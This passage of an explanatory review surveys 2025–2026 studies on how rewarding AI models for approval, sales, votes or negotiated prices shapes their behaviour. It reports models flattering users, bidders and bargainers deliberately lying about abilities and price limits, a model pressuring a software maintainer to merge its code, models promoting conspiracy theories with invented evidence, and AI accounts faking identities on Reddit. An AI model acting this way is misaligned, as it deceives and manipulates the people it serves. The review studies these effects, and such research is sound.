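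According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

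Before releasing the model, OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and its other tests generally looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it liked it, and the company released it based on their reaction. That trial was a poor test for sycophancy, because asking users whether they like a model can't reveal a fault that they like.

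OpenAI called this an early assessment, and its account doesn't describe a training run in which only the ratings changed. So the incident is good evidence that such ratings can mislead a developer, but weaker evidence of how much of the sycophancy they caused.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out mathematically when training on approval would have this effect. The usual method raises the reward while penalising the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. If training fully succeeds, the model's answers follow the rule

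new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

where ∝ means "is proportional to" and β (beta) measures how hard the training pushes towards high rewards. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the original model agrees with it in 40% of its answers. If agreeing earns one point more than correcting the user, agreement rises to 52% when β is 0.5, to 64% when β is 1 and to 83% when β is 2. A model that rarely agreed to begin with is safer. If it agreed in only 1% of its answers, a β of 2 would raise that to about 7%.

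However, the average reward can be a poor guide to whether training will increase agreement. Suppose every correction earns one point, while nine in ten agreeing answers earn nothing and the tenth is charming enough to earn four. Corrections earn more on average, and gentle training, with β at 0.25, lowers agreement slightly, from 40% to 38%. With β at 1, agreement rises to 61%, because stronger training heavily favors the few charming answers. A developer who checked after only a little training could conclude that the reward discouraged sycophancy.

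Shapira and colleagues trace the difference in reward to the people who rate the answers. If raters tend to prefer replies that agree with the user, a reward model that predicts their choices will score those replies higher, and further training strengthens this bias toward agreement. In the study's computational experiments, rewards favoured agreement on a substantial minority of prompts.

But models are also sycophantic for reasons other than raters' approval. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of small open models, saved at different stages of training. One of the two kinds of sycophancy they found appeared when a question came with somebody's wrong answer. Even models trained only to predict text gave such answers some weight, and they gave more to a professor's answer than to one from a stranger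 who was usually wrong.

The second kind appeared when the user objected to the model's answer. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", models trained only to predict text mostly kept their correct answers, and every model with further training gave them up more often. The finished models gave up more than half of the correct answers they held least firmly, and between 6% and 52% of those they held most firmly. When the user proposed a different answer, most of the finished models gave up firmly held answers almost as often as weakly held ones.

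In one family of models, this second kind was strongest after training on example answers, and later training on people's preferences reduced it. In another family, it grew at every stage. Both patterns fit the theory, in which the direction of the change depends on what the raters prefer. So a model can become sycophantic without being trained on approval, and that training doesn't always increase sycophancy.

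### Sycophancy in 2026

The GPT-4o update was an extreme case, but milder sycophancy is still common. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 leading models with people and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. If people endorsed 40 out of 100 actions, for example, the models would endorse about 60. They did so even when users described deceptive or illegal actions. In experiments with 2,405 participants, a single conversation with a sycophantic model made people less willing to take responsibility for their part in a conflict.

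For training, it matters whether people also rate sycophantic models more highly. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested this with four versions of GPT-5.4-mini that had different standing instructions. One was told to put accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful, one to be mildly agreeable, and one to be strongly agreeable. The fourth had no special instructions. They then ran all four on standard tests.

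| Version of the model | Correct on neutral questions | Still correct after repeated objections | Sides with both parties to the same conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 53.0% | 81.9% | 19.4% |
| No special instructions | 54.3% | 59.6% | 24.6% |
| Mildly agreeable | 53.6% | 44.7% | 40.7% |
| Strongly agreeable | 53.6% | 8.7% | 62.7% |

The first column shows that the four versions knew about the same amount, but they differed in how they responded when a user disagreed. The second column comes from a different set of questions, on which a simulated user kept arguing for another answer. A model that never changed its mind would do well on this test, but it would also fail to correct its mistakes when a user was right.

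The model without special instructions was already fairly sycophantic. When the user mentioned really liking the work under review, the model's review was more positive than it was without the remark in 94.7% of the comparisons that showed a difference. The figure for the accuracy-first version was 65.2%, and 50% would mean that the remark had no effect.

In a separate study, 200 people each discussed three political questions with one of the versions. On a five-point scale, they rated the accuracy-first version 3.66 for respect and the strongly agreeable one 4.47. For satisfaction, they rated the accuracy-first version 3.76 and the model with no special instructions 4.41. They did not rate the agreeable versions significantly higher than the model with no special instructions. A reward based on these ratings would therefore have pushed an accurate model towards that model's level of sycophancy,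 but not clearly beyond it.

These people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, so they weren't choosing falsehoods over facts, and the more accurate version had little chance to show its advantage. Naveed and Fain also couldn't tell whether people disliked hearing that they were wrong or only how the model told them. If the problem was tone, developers could make the model more tactful and lose less approval while keeping its accuracy, but if people preferred agreement itself, accuracy and approval would conflict.

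In another study, 198 people each used one of the versions to improve two emails. Those who used the accuracy-first version did not produce significantly better emails, so they saw no benefit that might make up for its bluntness. The tasks were easy, though, and honest criticism may help more on harder ones.

Developers can reduce sycophancy if they measure it. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, but slightly more likely to be excessively discouraging or moralising. A model that disagrees too readily is no more reliable than one that agrees too readily, so a test of sycophancy should include users who are right as well as users who are wrong.

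### Approval from people who have to live with the work

Unlike casual users, professional reviewers have to deal with the consequences of their decisions. The maintainers of a software project decide which proposed changes to merge, or accept into the shared code, and they or their colleagues must later fix whatever breaks. Cognition's benchmark FrontierCode 2.0, released in October 2026, grades a model's code on whether a project's maintainer would merge it. In November, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in the company's comparison.

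A maintainer's approval is a broader standard than passing tests. The stand-in reward that Wen and colleagues used for programming was the same for clear and tangled code, as long as the program passed two easy tests. A maintainer can reject tangled code simply because she can't follow it. That makes her more like the sceptical judge in the theory of disclosure, who holds vagueness against anyone who could have been clearer. The students in the experiment, by contrast, had to decide whether a program was correct, and when they couldn't follow its logic, they relied on a few tests that the model had learned to pass.

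A maintainer's approval is still an opinion, however, and any fault she misses gets merged. Using her standard as a training reward would also require an automatic grader in her place. A model trained against it could learn which faults the grader misses, just as the earlier model learned to satisfy two easy tests. How serious this is depends on how much the grader can check, for example by running the code or reading the rest of the project.

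Reviewers may also give in for reasons unrelated to the code. In a 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, a model pressured a maintainer to accept its code, although the test does not show what in the model's training caused this.

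## What do models learn when the reward is a sale, a vote or a good deal?

Unlike a juror or a maintainer, a shopper comparing two advertisements only has to decide which one appeals to her more. If she prefers the false one, training on her choices will reinforce it, even though nobody intended to reward lying. Several recent experiments have trained or tuned models on choices like hers. Some counted false statements, while others recorded only which side won or how good a price it got.

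### Competing for customers, voters and likes

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for electronic goods, campaign statements for congressional candidates, and social media posts about news articles. Each task used 1,024 products, candidates or articles for training and another 1,024 for testing. The instructions told the models to be persuasive but stay true to the source.

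Another model, GPT-4o-mini, played an audience of 20 characters. The model in training wrote two pitches for each product, and every character read both, wrote down its thoughts and chose one. The researchers compared two training methods. In rejection fine-tuning, they trained the model on the pitch that most characters preferred, along with the reasoning the model had written before it. In text feedback, they also trained the model to predict what each character would think of the pitches.

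Each trained model then competed with its untrained version for the audience's choices, so a win rate of 50% would mean training made no difference. With text feedback, Llama won 55.9% of contests in sales, 54.9% in elections and 52.4% on social media. Qwen won 50.5%, 53.0% and 57.5% in the same areas, so it hardly improved at selling.

A third model, GPT-4o, checked the messages for harmful content. The table shows the share it flagged before and after training with text feedback, with the relative change in brackets.

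| What the grader looked for | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.91% → 1.27% (+39.6%) | 2.28% → 2.60% (+14.0%) |
| Populist language in campaign statements | 26.69% → 29.87% (+11.9%) | 23.02% → 24.97% (+8.5%) |
| Numbers absent from the source, in campaign statements | 5.70% → 7.23% (+26.8%) | 5.08% → 6.41% (+26.2%) |
| Numbers absent from the source, in social media posts | 1.66% → 4.79% (+188.6%) | 7.78% → 5.53% (−28.9%) |
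| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in social media posts | 1.60% → 1.86% (+16.3%) | 0.98% → 1.37% (+39.8%) |

The paper's most striking figure is a 188.6% rise in disinformation, from 1.66% to 4.79% of Qwen's posts. The same measure fell for Llama. The paper counts any number that does not appear in the source as disinformation, whether or not it is true. In one example, the article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing and the trained model's post gave 80. One sales pitch described a watch case as "soft and flexible silicone", although the product description did not mention silicone.

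The abstract also pairs results from different models. The 4.9% gain in vote share comes from Llama trained with text feedback, while the 22.3% rise in disinformation comes from Qwen trained with rejection fine-tuning.

Some of the relative changes are based on very few messages. Out of 1,024 pitches, the number that contained misrepresentation rose from about 9 to 13 for Qwen and from about 23 to 27 for Llama, which could easily be chance. Qwen's rise from about 17 posts with unsupported numbers to about 49 is much less likely to be chance. Flagged content also increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and measure, which makes the overall pattern harder to dismiss.

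The pattern was weaker when El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience of characters described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Populism and misrepresentation again rose for both models under both training methods. But on average, unsupported numbers in campaign statements became neither more nor less common, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell by 5.7%.

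The grader agreed with human annotators on 88 of 100 messages. But that check included only about ten harmless messages for each measure, too few to rule out that the grader wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages. That error rate would be as large as the share of misrepresentation in Qwen's pitches before training.

The flagged claims can't explain most of the models' success either. The grader flagged only 2.6% of the trained Llama's pitches. Even if all of those won their contests, instead of half, they would account for only 1.3 percentage points of the 5.9-point gain in win rate. Unless the grader missed a great many falsehoods, the model mainly learned to write more appealing text, and a few more false claims came with it.

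The audience could not reward accuracy, because it saw only the messages and not the descriptions, biographies or articles they were based on. The reward model that wasn't given the story in the reading experiment had the same limitation. Training with such a judge adds false claims if they make a text more appealing and removes them if they don't, which may be why the results varied between models and audiences.

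Real people also preferred the trained model's pitches. El and Zou showed 38 participants pairs of Llama's pitches for 49 products, and the participants chose the trained version 520 times out of 925, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% in the simulation. The match is surprising because the paper's sample characters for the simulation are fictional, namely Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and an embittered actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*.

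This is good evidence that training on simulated customers can make a model more appealing to real ones, but weaker evidence about sales. The participants only indicated which description would make them more likely to buy. They spent no money and received no products, so they couldn't discover that a watch case was made of a different material than described. El and Zou note that real users may know enough to spot a fabrication and punish it. They also didn't test whether participants preferred the false pitches to the true ones.

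Companies can already train models this way. OpenAI's public training service accepted jobs to train GPT-4o-mini on the sales and social media tasks, but rejected the election task as unsafe.

### Bidding for a contract

In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) could check models' statements more directly, against facts they had written in advance. In each of 50 scenarios, two models competed for a client's contract, each with a private profile listing its real abilities, limitations, costs and timelines. GPT-4o played the client, who saw only what the bidders said, and also served as an auditor, who could compare their statements with the profiles.

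False statements were common from the start. The instructions did not mention deception, yet six leading models from 2025 each made at least one false claim in 84–94% of sessions. The figure was still 80–92% when bidders could question each other over several rounds. Bidders could challenge a rival's claims but could not see the evidence that would disprove them, unlike the drug companies, which could test each other's products.

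Ying and colleagues then let each model review one session and rewrite its own instructions for the next. Like training on wins, this revision aimed at winning, but it left the model itself unchanged. Deception was still not mentioned, yet GPT-5's win rate rose from 6% to 48% of bids, and the share of its turns that contained a falsehood rose from 64% to 78%. Across the six models, win rates rose by 16 to 42 percentage points and the share of turns with a falsehood by 12 to 20. The models' real abilities had not changed, so the extra wins came entirely from how they presented themselves.

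More lying is probably only part of the explanation. The number of distinct false claims per session rose only slightly, from 3.0–3.6 to 3.4–3.9. As with Llama's sales pitches, the bids may also have become more persuasive in ways that didn't involve false claims.

In other runs, the researchers told the models to revise their instructions towards honesty. Gemini 2.5 Pro then won every bid, and only about 40% of its turns contained a falsehood, compared with 82% when it revised its instructions without guidance. However, Gemini and another model, Kimi K2, made 5.3 to 5.4 distinct false claims per session, up from about 3.7. The researchers interpret this increase as the extra rhetorical effort needed to be honest. But they define the measure as the number of deceptive claims, so the simpler interpretation is that these models were not being honest. The runs therefore can't show how well an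 honest bidder would have done.

Many of the false claims were deliberate, in that the models proposed them in their written reflections. Without guidance, Gemini chose deception in its reflections in 80% of turns and Qwen in 60%. When asked to assess their own statements, the models recognised all the deception the auditor had found, but Gemini and Qwen missed about a third of it after revising their instructions towards deception. A developer who read the bidders' reflections would have found much of the deception.

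### Haggling over a price

In 2017, Mike Lewis and colleagues trained agents to divide a set of items through conversation. Some misled the other agent by feigning interest in an item that was worthless to them, so that they could later give it up as a concession. This is a familiar human tactic, and it happened to earn reward.

*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) measured both profit and honesty in current models. A buyer and a seller haggled over cheap groceries for up to six rounds. Each had a price limit. For rice, for example, the buyer could pay at most $2 and the seller could accept no less than $1, so any price in between left both better off. In some trials, only one of them knew the other's limit. GPT-5.2 then read the conversation and rated how honest each bargainer had been about its own limit, from 0 for outright lies to 4 for full openness. A 1 meant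 misleading but technically true statements, and a 2 meant withholding information without lying.

Even without special training, the five models tested averaged between 1.0 and 1.3 when they knew more than the other side. Misleading the other side didn't help them. When the seller knew both limits and the buyer didn't, Claude Sonnet 4.6 captured 70% of the possible gain from trade as the buyer but only 29% as the seller. Game theory predicts that the informed seller would get the larger share. The uninformed side tended to make an extreme demand, and the informed side moved towards it.

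Miceli-Barone and colleagues then trained agents using their profits as the reward. In several versions of the training, the agents struck better deals but became less honest. When the researchers trained a buyer and a seller together, both bargained aggressively, the seller came out ahead, and their combined gain was smaller than before training. Every deal in this game yields the full combined gain whatever the price, so that gain can shrink only if more negotiations fail.

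The honesty score covers what a bargainer claims about its own limit. Among lawyers, much of this would count as conventional bluffing. The experiment therefore shows that training on profit can increase bluffing, which is less serious than lying about the goods. In the bidding experiment, models misstated what they could deliver, which is closer to a used-car seller denying that the car was in a crash.

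Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a buyer with 30 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. When the buyer reached a deal, it received

reward = (budget − price) / (budget − seller's cost)

A failed negotiation earned nothing, and offering more than the budget lost the model a full point. In one example, the model was a buyer with $56 to spend on a cologne that had cost the seller $23.24. Before training, it opened at $50 and offered its whole budget on its second turn, which would earn a reward of zero. After training, it opened at $10, went up to $25 and then $30, said "I can go no higher", and bought the cologne for $30. Its reward was 0.79, which is the $26 it had left divided by the $32.76 difference between its budget and the seller's cost.

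The formula doesn't depend on whether that announcement was true. The reward is "verifiable" only in the sense that a program can check the price, and a good price doesn't show that the buyer's arguments were honest. It also doesn't leave the two sides better off overall, because the seller loses every dollar the buyer saves.

The buyer first learned to open with very low offers, which sellers kept refusing. It then raised its offers a little and made more deals. Finally, it lowered them again, but it had become better at keeping the seller talking, and about 90% of negotiations still ended in a deal. On 128 products it had not seen before, its average reward was 0.77, compared with 0.01 before training and 0.40 for GPT-5.4, a much more capable general model. The study tracked the buyer's reward, price, opening offer, agreements and budget violations, but not its honesty, so the remark about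 going no higher shows that the buyer made a false statement but not how often it did so.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, then trained a seller that faced three buyers and had too few messages to bargain fully with all of them. In their example, the seller had paid $18.75 for a stroller accessory listed at $34.99. It told one buyer that it could not accept less than the list price, then sold the item to that buyer for $32.50. Again, the researchers measured profit but not honesty.

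Much of this seller's improvement came from choosing the right customer. The share of its sales that went to the buyer with the largest budget rose from 57% before training to 99.5% after. Choosing customers well is a useful skill that needn't involve deception, but in this case the skill and deception were hard to separate. Each refusal to go below the list price also tested how much the buyer would pay, and the buyer's offers rose in response from $10.45 to $18 to $32.50. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) extended the method to sellers with several products in *Learning to Sell*. They measured profit, the matching of products to buyers and whether the seller followed the rules of the game. A seller that misled its customers could score well on all of these measures unless the rules included a separate check on honesty.

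*EvoEmo* (Long, Xu and colleagues, 2025) adjusted a buyer's emotions instead of training the model. On each turn, an instruction such as "You feel angry" set the buyer's tone. An evolutionary search tried different sequences of emotions, then combined and varied those that saved the most money in the fewest turns. In all nine pairings of three leading models, the evolved buyers saved more than buyers with a constant emotion or no emotional instructions. In one test, average savings rose from 11.4% after one round of the search to 41.7% after five.

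Long and colleagues measured savings, agreements and the length of negotiations, but did not count false statements. They describe sellers who threatened to raise the price or made false claims about demand and the condition of the product. They attribute these tactics to the search, but the search changed only the buyers. The models playing the sellers must already have been capable of such tactics, though emotional buyers may have provoked them.

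### Simulated trials

A simulated courtroom can supply verdicts as rewards, just as simulated customers can supply sales. *Strategic Persuasion with Trait-Conditioned Multi-Agent Systems for Iterative Legal Argumentation* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to choose the traits of a defence team, which is closer to learning which lawyer to pick than learning how to argue.

If the designers of a simulated trial decide in advance whether the defendant is guilty, as Ying and colleagues decided what each bidder could really do, they can count how often a new strategy frees the innocent and how often it frees the guilty. Those counts can show whether a better advocate corrects mistakes or causes them, which the Philadelphia data cannot. If guilt is not decided in advance, the simulation cannot show this either. It also has a weakness that real trials do not, because a strategy may win only by exploiting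 the habits of the model that plays the judge.

### Do the habits spread to other tasks?

Skills learned in these contests carry over to similar ones. Liu and colleagues trained their buyer against only one kind of seller, but it still earned an average reward of 0.41 when GPT-5.4 played the seller, compared with 0.18 when GPT-5.4 played both roles. However, the trained buyer reached fewer agreements, 75% compared with 91%. In the multi-buyer experiment, the trained seller also kept its lead over untrained models when it faced five buyers instead of three and their bargaining styles varied.

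Ying and colleagues tested whether deceptive strategies also carry over by having models develop a strategy in one bidding scenario and then use it in nine new ones. Without a developed strategy, the models won 11–22% of the time. Gemini and Qwen won every time with strategies developed under guidance to deceive, while Qwen won 67% of the time with one developed under guidance to be honest. Ying and colleagues conclude that deception is a general skill and that honesty has to be adapted to each situation.

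That conclusion goes further than the evidence. With nine scenarios, 67% is six wins, so the two strategies differ by only three contests. The honest strategies may not have been very honest, given the false claims the auditor counted. All nine scenarios were also bidding contests in which the client could not check anything. The test shows that misleading such a client works in more than one industry, but it doesn't show that a model that learns to do this will also mislead a patient or a colleague. The strategies were written instructions, so deleting them would remove any effect they had.

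Changes to the model itself are harder to undo and may affect its behaviour in other areas. El and Zou cite a 2025 experiment by Betley and colleagues, in which models trained on a narrow set of unsafe examples began to behave harmfully or deceptively outside that area. They also cite work by Kaczér and colleagues, who reduced such effects by penalising the model for moving away from its original behaviour, though this also lowered performance somewhat. Liu and colleagues set that penalty to zero when they trained their buyer.

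It is uncertain whether training on sales would have the same effect. Betley and colleagues chose unsafe examples, whereas the grader flagged under 3% of the sales pitches in *Moloch's Bargain*. A model that sees mostly honest examples may not learn a general habit of deceiving people. But a developer who checked only a few hundred pitches might not notice that the share of false ones had grown. El and Zou tested each model only on the task it was trained for. A more informative test would be to train a model to sell watch cases and then ask it questions on other subjects, where it has nothing to sell and the researchers know the answers.

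## Are true claims easier to argue for than false ones?

If people found true claims much easier to believe than false ones, rewarding a model for persuading them would mostly reward it for being right. The model could still lie, but lying would usually bring less reward. The simplest way to check is to have the same model argue for a true claim with some people and a false one with others, then compare how much each group's beliefs change.

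### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. An AI model then argued with them by text, either for the theory or against it, and participants rated their belief in it from 0 to 100 before and after. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true, so a model arguing against a theory was nearly always arguing for the true position.

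The first of four studies used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards and with instructions that allowed it to invent evidence for either side. Participants' belief in a conspiracy theory rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for it and fell by 12.1 points when the model argued against it. The difference between the two effects could easily be chance. Participants rated the arguments for the conspiracy as stronger and more informative than those against it, and they found the model no more biased when it argued for the conspiracy. The second study used the ordinary GPT-4o, which argued for the conspiracy in 97% of conversations when instructed to, and the effect was much the same.

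A model rewarded in proportion to how far it shifted people's beliefs would therefore have done as well by promoting falsehoods as by correcting them. But the truth had some advantages that the averages don't show.

In the first study, 16% of the people who heard arguments against their theory moved at least 40 points towards the model's side, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it. Suppose a judge with a high standard of proof gave the model a reward of 1 for a shift of at least 40 points and nothing otherwise. Arguing for the truth would then earn an average of 0.16 per conversation, and arguing for the falsehood 0.07. Part of the gap may come from the scale. Participants started at 55 on average, which left more room to fall than to rise. For example, somebody who started at 65 could fall by 40 points but not rise by 40.

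Corrections also worked. After the conversation, the researchers told people who had heard arguments for a conspiracy that the model might have deceived them, and a second model rebutted the first model's false claims. In the first study, belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below where it had started. In the fourth study, people who had heard arguments against their theory kept their new opinion after the same kind of correction. However, the correcting model could read the whole conversation and the first model's instructions. Few judges get help from anyone who knows so exactly which claims are false, and some judges decide before such help could arrive.

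The last advantage appeared in the fourth study, where 1,272 participants wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. In conversations where the model argued its assigned side, arguments against a conspiracy changed these posts about three times as much as arguments for one, although private beliefs moved by similar amounts. Costello and colleagues suggest that people take more care when their reputation is at stake. If so, a judge who has to sign and publish her reasons might be harder to mislead than an anonymous rater, but nobody in this study had to publish anything.

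### Telling the model to be accurate

In the third study, the researchers no longer allowed GPT-4o to invent evidence and told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The table compares the first three studies. The false claims are those that an AI fact-checker with web access scored below 40 out of 100.

| Version of GPT-4o | False claims, arguing for | Rise in belief | False claims, arguing against | Fall in belief |
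|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards, free to invent | 26.5% | 13.6 | 11.8% | 12.1 |
| Ordinary, free to invent | 22.8% | 11.9 | 4.5% | 12.9 |
| Ordinary, told to be accurate | 5.9% | 4.6 | 4.0% | 11.0 |

The instruction barely reduced the true side's effect but cut the false side's by more than half. In about 15% of the conversations where the model was supposed to promote the theory, it didn't, and it often argued against the theory instead. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. Since the average across both groups was a rise of 4.6 points, belief must have risen by about 8 points in the others, compared with 12 before the instruction. So a little over half of the reduction in the false side's effect came from weaker arguments, and the rest from the model not promoting the theory.

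Training on persuasion would probably first weaken a model's willingness to change sides. A model that changes sides fails to persuade its listener of the position it was supposed to defend, so a reward for winning would penalize it every time. The experiment tested an instruction without any such reward.

In the fourth study, whose prompts again allowed models to invent claims, GPT-5.2 showed similar restraint without the instruction. It argued against the conspiracy in 62.5% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote it and refused outright in 15.6%, and belief fell by 14 points on average. Three other leading models of early 2026 mostly promoted the conspiracy as instructed. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points with 41% of its claims false, Grok 4 by 20.9 points with 82% false, and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1 points with 89% false. These models differ in many other ways, but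 the most persuasive of the three had the smallest share of false claims, and there's no sign here that a larger share makes a model more persuasive.

A model can also mislead people without lying. Costello and colleagues found in their first two studies that belief in the conspiracy still rose by about 11 points in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims. The model could choose which facts to leave out, like a car seller who answers every question truthfully but never mentions that the car was in a crash. Checking each statement would reduce the reward for misleading people but not eliminate it.

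### More claims, and more false ones

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to training a model on what listeners decide. Across three studies, 76,977 people in Britain discussed political issues with one of 19 models. The researchers used 56,283 of these conversations to train a reward model that predicted how much a listener's opinion would change. At each turn of a new conversation, a model wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one predicted to change the listener's opinion most. This method leaves the model itself unchanged, but it selects replies by the same signal that reinforcement learning would use.

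Selecting replies in this way made two open Llama models shift opinions by a further 2.3 points and reduced their share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. It made leading commercial models only about 0.6 points more persuasive. Training the Llama models to imitate some 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations raised their accuracy by 4.9 points but didn't make them significantly more persuasive.

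The loss of accuracy was larger between two versions of GPT-4o. The March 2025 version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.5 points lower. OpenAI changed the model's training between the two versions but didn't publish how, so nobody outside the company can say whether the gain in persuasiveness caused the loss of accuracy.

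Accuracy seems to fall because the most persuasive models make more claims. The researchers gave the models eight strategies, and supplying facts and evidence persuaded people most, ahead of storytelling and appeals to the listener's values. With that strategy, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the others, and the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. In the most persuasive conditions, models made 22.1 claims per conversation and 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16.0%. Listeners in those conditions therefore heard more false claims per conversation (about 6.6 instead of 0.9), but also more true ones (about 15.5 instead of 4.7).

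The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the larger Llama model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Across all conditions, the researchers found no positive association between the number of false claims and persuasion after controlling for the total number of claims. This fits the view in *Persuasion as Market Making* (Binder, 2026) that most persuasion works by showing people true evidence that something is in their interest.

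Even so, a reward for persuasion gives a model little incentive to check its facts. In this study, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 more points of persuasion. If that relationship is causal, a model that removed its 6.6 false claims without replacing them would lose about 2 of the 15.9 points of persuasion seen in the most persuasive conditions. That loss is small, but training only on the listener's decision would still discourage the model from removing false claims.

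Other techniques may favour falsehood. *Understanding the impact of persuasion techniques in climate change mis- and disinformation* (Nohlen, 2026) reports an experiment in which 5,121 people in five European countries read true and false statements about the climate, some of which used one of seven rhetorical devices. Overall, the devices reduced agreement, mainly with the true statements. Appeals to authority and false either-or choices helped false statements relative to true ones, while name-calling hurt both. An advocate that learned from results would therefore avoid name-calling and keep appeals to authority for its weaker cases.

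### Faster than a champion

The large number of claims also helps to explain why AI now beats expert human persuaders. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) analysed 18,978 conversations, most of them about British policy. The human persuaders included ordinary people, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them former world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Listeners did not know whether they were talking to a person or a model.

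The AI models moved listeners' opinions 8.2 points further than ordinary people did, 5.9 points further than the canvassers and 4.6 points further than the debaters. Then 43 of the debaters practised against the AI, saw how persuasive each of their earlier conversations had been and read what the AI would have said in their place. Afterwards they did only 1.0 point better, which could be chance.

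Limiting the AI to roughly the debaters' message length and speed did close the gap. The debaters had written about 54 words per message and taken about 95 seconds over each, while the AI had written 294 words almost instantly. Under the limits, the AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it did exactly as well as the coached debaters.

The limit reduced words, speed and claims together, so this test can't separate their effects. Shorter and slower messages also give listeners more time to think of objections. But other evidence points to the number of claims. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%. Within conversations, the number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of words did.

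Listeners apparently couldn't tell false claims from true ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with listeners' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up, and listeners didn't discount false claims any more than true ones. However, they were giving opinions on policy, and a judge who has to decide a question of fact may read more suspiciously.

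### Listeners who can walk away

So far there is little sign of this persuasive power in public life. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) looked for it in the American midterm elections of November 2026. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and Republicans spent about 90% of that. If the advertisements had worked, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted, but in key races the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points.

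That is weak evidence, since many things affect an election and advertisements aren't conversations. In the 2025 experiments, a conversation with a model was 41–52% more persuasive than a written message from the same model. Tadepalli's figures on chatbots are more informative. One campaign that used a chatbot to text voters reported that 1.7% of them replied, and that 10–20% of those who replied continued the conversation for an hour or more. At those rates, 170 of every 10,000 voters texted would reply, and 17 to 34 would continue for an hour or more.

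In an article for the research organisation Forethought, *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026) also gives more weight to the lack of visible effects than to the experiments. Linch places AI somewhere between an average person and an average professional at persuasion in the broad sense, which includes building relationships and shaping what large groups pay attention to. Linch is sceptical of the most practical result from Hackenburg and colleagues, in which AI raised more for charity than professional fundraisers did. Participants were deciding what to do with a £1 bonus, and the AI's lead was about 15 pence.

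One of Linch's examples suggests the opposite. Researchers in Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. The accounts seem to have changed minds more often than 98% of the forum's users, partly by inventing identities such as a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. This happened outside the laboratory, but the people posting their opinions had asked for arguments. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that the hard part of persuasion is getting somebody's attention, which would explain what happened both on the forum and in the midterms.

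Judges don't have this protection, because jurors can't leave during a closing argument and paid raters are supposed to read to the end. Laboratory experiments are therefore a better guide to judges than to voters. Their conditions are also close to those of a rater, who reads a stranger's text for a few minutes and then decides.

When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed their listeners again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. That decline is a problem for a campaign whose voters go to the polls months later. But a model rewarded for a rater's decision is rewarded within minutes, when the effect is strongest.

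Judges may also resist less when they know they are dealing with an AI. In experiments reported in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), a model argued against people's views on questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some participants believed they were talking to a person, and others believed they were talking to a chatbot. Those who believed it was a chatbot argued back less, apparently because they saw little point in trying to change its mind, and they were persuaded more. An opponent could raise the objections that such judges don't voice.

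### Right answers that look wrong

All these listeners could err by believing something false. As models become more capable than the people who judge them, judges more often make the opposite error of rejecting correct answers.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, each with a definite answer from an expert. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49. Its score looked lower at first because several more of its answers didn't match the experts'. When the researchers went back to the experts, they found subtle mistakes in the human solutions, and every corrected solution agreed with the model's.

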